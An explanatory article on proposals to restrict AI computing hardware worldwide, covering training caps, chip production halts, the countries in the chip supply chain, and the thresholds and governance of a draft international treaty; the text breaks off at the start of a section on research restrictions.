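# Restricting Compute Worldwide: The International Agreement It Would Need and What It Would Cost

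## What would a worldwide restriction on compute cover?

A worldwide restriction on compute is a proposed international agreement that would hold back artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting the computing hardware it needs. Most of its advocates fear that companies will soon build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. They disagree about how much to restrict. Some would forbid only the largest new AI projects and leave every machine running, while others would close factories that also make the chips in phones.

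### What AI runs on

Compute means either the hardware that AI developers use or the amount of calculation they do on it. They measure calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A FLOP count gives the total amount of calculation, not how fast it is done.

Developers train a model by feeding enormous quantities of text and other data through a program while a computer gradually adjusts billions of numerical settings to improve the output. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. A single answer needs far less hardware than a training run, but the same chips can do both. Anyone who wants to forbid large training runs but allow chatbots therefore has to find out what the chips are being used for.

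An AI chip is a processor built for these calculations and normally installed in a data centre, a building full of computers with heavy-duty power and cooling systems. The standard example is Nvidia's H100. It costs around $30,000, draws about as much power as an average American home, and does AI work tens to thousands of times faster than an ordinary computer processor, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newer chips do more than an H100, so analysts count chips in H100-equivalents.

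Suppose a company trains a large model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the low precision that AI uses, and in practice perhaps 40 per cent of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is the same order of magnitude as the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It estimates that run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips in the example would cost $3 billion, excluding the building. They would draw somewhat more than 100 megawatts. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* gives a figure in line with this for the largest run to date and compares it to the demand of a small city.

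The largest data centres now have far more computing power than such runs need. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated that one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of that size in the same time (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, one of several to have held the record for size, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

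Most of the world's other computing runs on different hardware. Ordinary data centres run websites, email and bank records, largely on general-purpose processors. Phones and laptops are poor substitutes for AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 blog post in favour of chip controls, estimates that a bad actor would have to link 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world to train one leading model. AI hardware is therefore fairly easy to separate from everything else once it is in use, but harder to separate at the factory, because AI chips and phone chips are made partly on the same production lines.

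### Four degrees of restriction

The proposals fall into four degrees, and many combine more than one.

| Degree | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Training runs above a stated number of FLOP | Smaller runs, inference on permitted models, production of new AI chips |
| AI-chip production halt | Production of new AI chips | Training and inference on chips already installed; production of chips for phones, computers and cars |
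| AI-compute shutdown | Use of AI chips already installed, and with it large-scale training and inference | Ordinary data centres, phones and computers; chipmaking for them |
| General chip halt | All advanced chipmaking, including for phones, computers and cars | Devices people already own, until they wear out; production of older types of chip |

A training cap would restrict users the least but require the most inspection. The two draft treaties described below would both set it at 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. The 100,000 chips in the example above would exceed that cap in about seven hours. Every large AI data centre would therefore keep running hardware that could break the cap within hours, and compliance would depend on someone monitoring what that hardware computes.

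What a production halt forbids is much easier to define, but the effect would come slowly, because companies could keep training models on every chip they already have. They could even do giant training runs that a training cap would forbid. A halt would still hurt the industry from the first month, because AI developers already cannot buy enough chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the whole build-out.

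Only an AI-compute shutdown would take away services that people use today. It would affect more than chatbots, because weather modellers, medical-imaging specialists and other scientists use the same chips. It would also need a production halt, or new chips would soon replace the old ones. A general chip halt would affect people who have never used AI.

### Where the proposals came from

The oldest of these ideas was meant to delay whole brain emulation, the running of a copy of a human brain on a computer, and had little to do with today's AI. *Slowing Moore's Law*, written around 2012 by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, examines how a government might do this. Emulation would need vastly more computing power than existed, which depended on Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computation. Moore's law in turn depended on a handful of extremely expensive chip factories, known as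 fabs, and fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. A state or coalition could therefore slow the trend by regulating the fabs, or stop it by ending research or destroying the fabs. On the scale above, this is a general chip halt or a milder slowdown by the same means. Gwern warned that more expensive processors would affect low-power devices and poor countries first, and that slower growth kills people. The essay examines whether such a policy could work and expressly declines to argue that anyone should adopt it.

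In March 2023, days after an open letter asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that six months would be far from enough. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years as methods improved. He also wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the type of chip on which most AI runs, and to track every GPU sold. He therefore proposed both a training cap and an AI-compute shutdown, but not a halt to chip production.

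People mainly remembered the enforcement clause. Yudkowsky wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even one in a country outside the agreement, and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. Some readers saw nothing unusual in this, given his premises, and pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Others replied that neither reactor belonged to a nuclear power, whereas a Chinese data centre would. The disagreement depends largely on how likely each side thinks catastrophe is, since somebody who thinks it nearly certain will accept a risk of nuclear war that looks insane to somebody who puts the chance below 20 per cent.

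Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) put the idea into a draft treaty. It would cap the compute used for training, with parties lowering the cap over time, and would also forbid the use of finished models above the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It also caps training, and it would limit research and require AI chips to be gathered in monitored sites. People could keep using current AI, and factories could keep making AI chips as long as the coalition tracked them.

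The proposals of 2026 target chip production. In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, posted on the forum LessWrong, the technology executive Itay Knaan Harpaz (2026) argues for stopping the production and sale of new AI chips for data centres while leaving installed ones running. His argument starts from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. These trail the best closed models by three to fifteen months, depending on the measure, and researchers have stripped the safety training from one of them in under an hour for less than $2.50. In his view, even perfect safety work at the leading companies protects people only for the length of that lag, so the only lasting remedy is to limit the chips on which anyone could train a dangerous model.

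Knaan Harpaz prefers this to a training cap because he thinks a data centre is easy to hide and a fab is not. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that large data centres are also hard to hide, given their size, heat and power lines. If that is right, a cap becomes enforceable and he has less reason to prefer the blunter measure. Harpaz also concedes that existing chips might already suffice for dangerous training runs, which is a large concession when one building can repeat GPT-4's training 70 times in three months. He replies that a halt would at least limit the size of future runs, and that the most dangerous abilities will probably need much larger ones.

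In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published a milder proposal in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. It aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, not to prevent it, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would place nearly all AI chips under mutual inspection and then gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI. This is closest to a training cap, but the ceiling rises over time, while Yudkowsky's and Miotti's fall. A reader asked why governments with that much resolve would not simply destroy the chips, the fabs and the machines inside the fabs. One of the scenario's writers replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden stock of chips would be worth far more once the rest were gone.

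### Krueger's plan to dismantle the supply chain

The reader's question describes a plan the AI researcher David Krueger had published that spring. He calls it systematically dismantling the compute supply chain, and he has supported some version of it since 2023. Governments would get rid of both the AI chips already in data centres and the factories that make them. He says this goes well beyond Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres.

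Krueger was responding to *The AI Doc*, a documentary that presented a choice between a future in which governments watch everything people do with AI and one in which nobody does and terrorists use it to make biological weapons. He thinks restricting hardware would avoid that choice, because if nobody has the machines to build or run a dangerous system, the state has no reason to read anyone's conversations. Some monitoring would remain, mainly of former chip industry workers who might secretly resume their work, but he says this would fall far short of mass surveillance.

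He fears how governments will react if they reject this course and later become alarmed. If dangerous AI gets cheaper every year, they may gradually increase their control over users until it amounts to mass surveillance. If a disaster comes suddenly, they may bomb each other's data centres and risk a world war. He would prefer a deliberate international commitment that lets countries check on each other and compensates owners. If the United States and China agreed, that might be enough to bring in the rest, and he regards the United States, which leads the race, as the main obstacle.

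Krueger argues that undoing a decade of progress in AI hardware would mainly deprive consumers of AI itself, because phones and laptops have not improved much in that time. This is plausible if governments remove AI chips and leave other chipmaking alone. But he also speaks of closing the most advanced fabs and even the mines that supply their silicon, and phone makers depend on those too. They could return to older designs only if other factories had room to build them. One reader asked whether he meant to close TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, altogether, since he seemed to expect new phones and laptops to keep appearing. Another compared the plan to fighting cholera by cutting off the water, because hospitals, banks and laboratories all depend on computers. That is a strong objection to a general chip halt but a much weaker one to removing only AI chips. Krueger's plan combines at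 least a production halt and an AI-compute shutdown. Whether it is also a general chip halt depends on which factories he would close, and he allows that governments might need a broader restriction to be safe.

He argues that delay weakens the plan because any round-up will miss some chips, and if it misses a fixed share, the number missed grows with the world's total. Meanwhile, more countries learn how to make advanced chips and downloadable models become more capable, so people can do more harm with the leftover hardware. At some point governments could no longer rule out that someone was building a dangerous system on it. They would again be tempted to spy on everyone and to build such a system first.

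### The dispute over hardware

Supporters want to restrict hardware because chips, unlike algorithms and data, can't be copied and sent across borders in seconds. Chips are also expensive, and their supply chain includes steps that only one company can perform. They tend to be where inspectors could find them. In an August 2026 interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, estimated that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Supporters consider the drawbacks of a restriction acceptable when weighed against the risk of human extinction. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, burdening industry and financial markets, and opening some paths to authoritarian rule, but they still think it worthwhile if the chance of extinction is even 10 per cent.

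Some opponents doubt that number. Semafor reported that, in reaction to Plan A, those who want faster AI progress dismissed the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Without that danger, a restriction would only sacrifice advances in medicine, science and growth. Others take the danger seriously but object to the restriction. Whoever controlled the world's compute would hold great power, and critics called even the mild Plan A a global panopticon. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement once technology, leaders or the balance of power have changed. Governments could also use the same chokepoints to compete with each other. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has argued for tight export controls on chips to keep the United States ahead of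 China. Yudkowsky, Miotti and Knaan Harpaz all acknowledge that hardware limits may become less effective as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

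## Which countries and companies would have to agree?

Making an AI chip takes work from at least half a dozen countries, and a restriction has to bind every country that could continue without the others. A halt to AI-chip production would need the agreement of the United States, China, Taiwan and South Korea. The Netherlands, Germany and Japan would also have to join, or someone could eventually equip new factories with their machines. A shutdown of existing chips would need many more governments, because data centres are spread across more countries than chip factories are.

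### The supply chain, step by step

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. Each machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and only Zeiss, in Germany, supplies the mirrors. American export controls keep the machines out of China, and Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own until after 2030. In the meantime, Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These can print fairly advanced chips only by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error.

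Factories also need machines to deposit, etch and inspect layers of material, some a few atoms thick. The leading makers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, even a technologically advanced country would probably need over a decade to replicate the entire supply chain. The paper describes its ideas as first drafts and warns against treating them as authoritative.

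TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all AI processors in only a couple of plants, as MIRI pointed out in a post about countries that might stay outside its proposed agreement. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are its closest rivals, and could take over some of its work if Taiwan alone stopped making chips. China's main contract chipmaker, SMIC, is further behind. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage through 2030.

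Chipmakers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside processors, which sit idle if data reaches them too slowly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the HBM market. Epoch AI's figures imply that China will make only about 1 per cent of the world's usable supply in 2026. On an optimistic assumption, the rate at which China starts processing HBM wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) could rise eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030.

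American companies design most AI chips. Among the five largest suppliers in the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia provided about 66 per cent of new AI computing power, Google 22, AMD and Amazon 5 each, and China's Huawei 3, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Design is a weaker chokepoint than fabrication, because Google and Amazon both became chip designers but still rely on the same few factories. Huawei is three to four years behind Nvidia.

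The last step is running the chips. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A rival could replace a data centre much faster than a chip factory. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data centre takes 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. These estimates assume that the owner can buy the chips.

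### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips in early 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A few months later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google owned about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a stock nearer 20 million at the end of 2025. Both figures are now far too low, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the entire stock at the start of the year. Governments that spend a year negotiating would therefore have more than twice as many chips to account for by the end.

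Estimates by country are rougher, partly because the best data record who owns the chips, not where they are, and American companies often build abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the United States' share of high-performance AI computing at around 75 per cent in 2025 and the European Union's at under 5 per cent. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which covers 482 known clusters, gives the United States 77.6 per cent and China 10.8 per cent, leaving about 12 per cent for everyone else.

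The estimate for China fits the ownership data once smuggled chips are included. Chinese companies had legally bought just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Legal purchases and smuggled chips together come to nearly 2 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the world's stock.

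Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press article citing the South China Morning Post, puts this capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Beijing could forbid its companies to use those chips, but only the countries hosting them could switch them off.

### Huawei's Horinger data centre

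Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment. The size and number of the cooling units indicate how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside can use. Cottier and Bye then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings.

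Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and the top of the interval is only an eighth. Epoch AI found just two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. The paper puts Horinger's cost so far at $6.4 billion, or around $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $50,000 at the New Carlisle site in Indiana.

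Horinger also depends on foreign parts. Nearly all its chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C, and a teardown of that model found a processor made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of both. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so Horinger's chips are a poor guide to what China could make if other countries cut it off completely.

Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 is 1.5 million chips with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. About 240,000 of these chips use Chinese HBM, and another 750,000 use slower memory that China can make. The remaining half million depend on foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

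Even these figures may overstate the chips' performance, because they are theoretical. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei hardware but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

### Why neither companies nor one country could do it alone

Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, but an agreement among a few chief executives to restrict compute could be challenged under antitrust law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar proposal, that the industry slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers accuse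 the companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to progress more slowly than competition would make them, which they say reduces the value of a paid subscription. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety discussions. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs say they do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their complaint is about a private agreement, so it would not apply to a slowdown that a government imposed by law.

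A waiver would remove the legal risk but would not make a private agreement effective. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that they rent them from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. If the two developers stopped renting, the owners could rent the same chips to somebody else. The agreement also would not bind Chinese developers.

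Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US government imposed a halt on its own, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Recent estimates of the American lead are similar or slightly longer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, put it at several months or more. In November, Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put it at nine months, up from an earlier range of three to six.

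Chinese companies might catch up with American ones without overtaking them, however. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says they have stayed close partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and by getting around export controls. If Anthropic is right, Chinese companies could use existing American models to reach today's frontier but would have nothing newer to copy. They would also have far less hardware. Wang thinks the United States has seven times as much computing power as China, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. On the other hand, American researchers might move to countries where their work was still legal.

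Scher and colleagues thought that a halt by both the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next-closest country caught up, likely in a couple of years. That estimate is hard to check because no other country is close. All the major AI data centres reported in Europe seem to have less computing power combined than the American one at New Carlisle. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for large AI sites, but a year later nobody had started building. Two years would be quick for a country starting from scratch, but seizing an American-owned data centre already running on its territory would be much quicker. With American and Chinese buyers gone, TSMC would also have plenty of chips to sell to everyone else, unless the US government blocked the sales.

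### The smallest coalition for each restriction

Which countries would have to agree to a training cap depends on where negotiators set it. The draft treaties set it at 10²⁴ FLOP, which a training run on 1,000 H100s could exceed in about a month. Those chips would cost about $30 million, which almost any government could afford, so the agreement would need more than the few countries with leading AI companies. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, closer to the size of today's largest runs, would take about 30,000 H100s three months to exceed. Fewer countries could do that, but the higher cap would also allow much more capable models.

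No single country could halt chip production. If only Taiwan stopped, manufacturers could turn to Samsung and Intel. If only South Korea withheld its memory, Micron would still make some, and Huawei has shown that chips can use slower types of memory. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have to act together to stop production outside China, and China would have to stop its own. Agreement from the Netherlands, where ASML is based, is less urgent because a ban on selling new EUV machines would not stop the ones already in use. But the Netherlands, Germany and Japan matter for keeping the halt in place over many years.

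An AI-compute shutdown has no comparable shortcut. By the country shares above, the United States and China host about 85 to 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If both had switched everything off at the end of 2025, the rest of the world would still have had 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents, more than twenty times the 100,000-chip cluster that could train a model close to the scale of Grok 4. The number of countries that would have to agree is also likely to grow. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI site operating by mid-2026, but Australia and France are planning sites that would draw about a gigawatt, and the Gulf states are using energy and capital to attract developers.

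| Restriction | Smallest workable coalition | What a missing member could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap at 10²⁴ FLOP | Every country with about 1,000 AI chips | Break the cap within a month |
| Training cap at 10²⁶ FLOP | The United States, China and other countries with tens of thousands of AI chips at one site | Break the cap within a few months |
| AI-chip production halt | The United States, China, Taiwan and South Korea; later also the Netherlands, Germany and Japan | Keep making chips, or equip new factories |
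| AI-compute shutdown | Every country that hosts a large AI data centre | Keep training and running models |
| General chip halt | The production-halt countries, plus others with advanced fabs, such as Ireland and Israel, where Intel has plants | Make AI chips in factories meant for other products |

These are minimum lists of countries, and they do not show how hard it would be to get each one to sign. Chips are a major source of income for Taiwan and South Korea, for example. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could persuade nearly all other states to join. But the chokepoint countries could also join a rival coalition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States and other democracies to pool their supply-chain strengths to build AI infrastructure faster than authoritarian states. That coalition would include many of the same governments, but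 China would be its target instead of a partner.

### Would a production halt be simple?

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* says that it "would be simple to stop the production of new AI chips", with fairly light monitoring of a few key suppliers. As a technical claim, this is reasonable for production outside China, because inspectors would have few plants to visit and nobody could build another TSMC in secret.

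China is the difficulty because it is building a second supply chain for advanced chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity for these chips would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and called even the first figure conservative. SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, and Huawei is also building its own factories. One participant in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion, argued that China might overtake the United States in computing power after 2030, because by then it might have mastered EUV lithography and would have fewer problems with electricity supply.

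Epoch AI argues that processors are useless without memory, and that China will be short of high-bandwidth memory for years. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of it as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. This is a good reason to doubt that China will win a race for computing power soon, but it is less reassuring for a production halt, because Huawei would not need to keep up with Nvidia once Nvidia had stopped. Huawei's output for 2026 would fill almost nine clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone, not far short of the world's total at the end of 2025.

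A halt without China would therefore only be a stricter version of today's export controls. It could still slow Chinese production, because Chinese factories rely on foreign DUV machines, and Anthropic wants governments to restrict the servicing of these machines as well as their sale. But these measures would reduce Chinese output over time rather than end it, as a halt is supposed to do.

Export controls also make China less dependent on the chokepoints that a halt would use. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, after tighter American rules interrupted Nvidia's official sales there. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's push for independence threatens the lead of the United States and its allies. Selling China more chips would make it easier to cut off from new ones later, but it would already have millions more to train on. *China's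 AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If China later builds its own EUV machines and enough memory, other countries will have little left to withhold, and a production halt will depend almost entirely on Beijing's consent.

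## What would the agreement have to say?

The parties would have to agree on how large a training run may be, who may keep AI chips and where, and who may change those rules later. The most detailed attempt at such an agreement is the draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with historical precedents and most with a commentary. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's numbers as best guesses for governments to revise, and leave many technical definitions to annexes that nobody has written yet.

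In Article I, each country promises not to build superintelligence or let anyone build it on its territory. That promise would be hard to enforce on its own, because the draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and inspectors couldn't safely wait to see whether a model met that definition. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what new models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose to limit the amount of computation, which is easier to define and measure. The draft treats anyone who exceeds the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

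### The thresholds and the 16-chip limit

Developers could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to submit the training code, give supervised access to the data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. Nobody could go above 10²⁴ FLOP unless the agreement's technical staff made an exception, such as one for self-driving cars or medical technology.

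A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of a model after its main training run. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot take back downloaded copies, but they could forbid large changes to them.

The main cap is deliberately below the current level. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the cap there because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because better methods will make future models of the same size more capable. They compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of warships they had already built.

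These limits would mean little if people could train on unmonitored hardware, so the draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university lab.

The number 16 follows from the two main thresholds. Suppose each chip does 10¹⁵ useful FLOP a second, so that 16 chips do 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in 625,000 seconds, or a little over seven days. The upper threshold is a hundred times higher and would take them about two years. Larger clusters would reach it much sooner.

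| Training compute | What the draft requires above this level | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval from inspectors | 7 days | 3 hours | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | No post-training | 10 weeks | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training at all | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours |

These times assume an efficient operator, who uses a number format that doubles an H100's usual speed and achieves half of the chip's theoretical maximum in that format. At a more ordinary 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. It makes sense to base a treaty on the faster rate, since a cheat would try to be efficient.

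Somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore break the approval rule in little more than a week. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Breaking the main cap with 16 chips would take two years of continuous running, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical. If the limit were 1,000 chips, somebody could break the cap in 12 days. A limit of one or two chips would be safer, but governments would have to search for hardware in ordinary homes and offices. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already hard to find, and Scher and colleagues expect even the 16-chip limit to be a challenge.

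The weak point is the limit on post-training. Someone could download a powerful model and exceed that limit in ten weeks, using only the 16 chips that the agreement lets people keep unmonitored. The draft allows for cutting the number of chips to eight, but that would only extend the time to about five months.

Two of the definitions close loopholes. An owner might split a large cluster into groups of 16, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other or work together on a task. A developer might switch to a less precise number format and claim that each operation should count for less, so the draft counts every operation in full.

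A larger gap is that the draft mostly restricts training and lets people go on using existing models, which is only safe if those models are not dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can cause a catastrophe, or automate much of AI research, governments will have to control inference as well. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. Models have improved greatly since then, and AI companies now use them for a growing share of their own research. A government that adopted the text today would have to decide whether it also needed to limit inference, and doing so would require much more intrusive monitoring.

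Under Article VII of the draft, if inspectors cannot establish what a site's chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. The better the inspectors' methods are when the agreement takes effect, the more AI the public would keep.

### Old chips and new ones

Each country would have 120 days to list every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and permission. Owners would also need a witness to scrap broken chips, since they could otherwise easily hide chips by reporting them destroyed.

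The 120-day deadline does not match the timetable in the draft's appendix. Under that timetable, authorities register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100, but do not finish registering 16-chip clusters until the second year. Most countries would therefore miss the deadline even if they kept to the timetable. The delay would be less serious than it sounds, because most of the world's AI chips are in a small number of very large sites.

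Factories could continue to make AI chips, but only if inspectors could follow each chip from the production line to a monitored data centre. The US-China council that would run the agreement could also limit yearly output to what is needed to replace old chips, plus "modest expansion". Nvidia alone is on course to more than double the world's stock of AI chips in 2026, so holding growth to a modest rate would mean cancelling most planned production, which could cost the industry a great deal. The council could therefore come close to halting production, even though the draft permits chipmaking.

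Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to countries outside the agreement. They would also need permission to sell those countries other advanced chips, which the draft defines as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That includes the processors in practically all modern phones and laptops. Members would trade these ordinary chips with each other as before, but a country that stayed out could run short of them as well as AI chips.

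Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state, so Taiwan could hardly sign as an equal party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

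### Who would make the decisions

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and decide everything by consensus. Below it, specialists at a Coalition Technical Body would propose changes to the thresholds and supervise the chips. In an emergency, the body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

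An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave more countries a say. Its council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, and would make most decisions by simple majority. If the agency did not respond to a proposed training run within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. The November draft instead gives the United States and China each a veto, which should make it easier for them to sign because neither could be outvoted.

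Because of the vetoes, a deadlock would lead to stricter controls in some cases and looser ones in others. If the two countries disagreed about a training run, it would not happen. If they disagreed about an emergency cut in the threshold, the old limit would return after a month. Either could also block a short-notice inspection, including one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to rely on their own intelligence services as well.

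Countries outside the council would have little power. They could suggest amendments at a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore the suggestions and amend the agreement without their consent. South Korea and the Netherlands would be handing control over some of their most valuable exports to a body in which they had no vote. The draft allows the council to admit more members, and countries that control a chokepoint would have good reason to demand a seat before signing.

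### Why the draft restricts research

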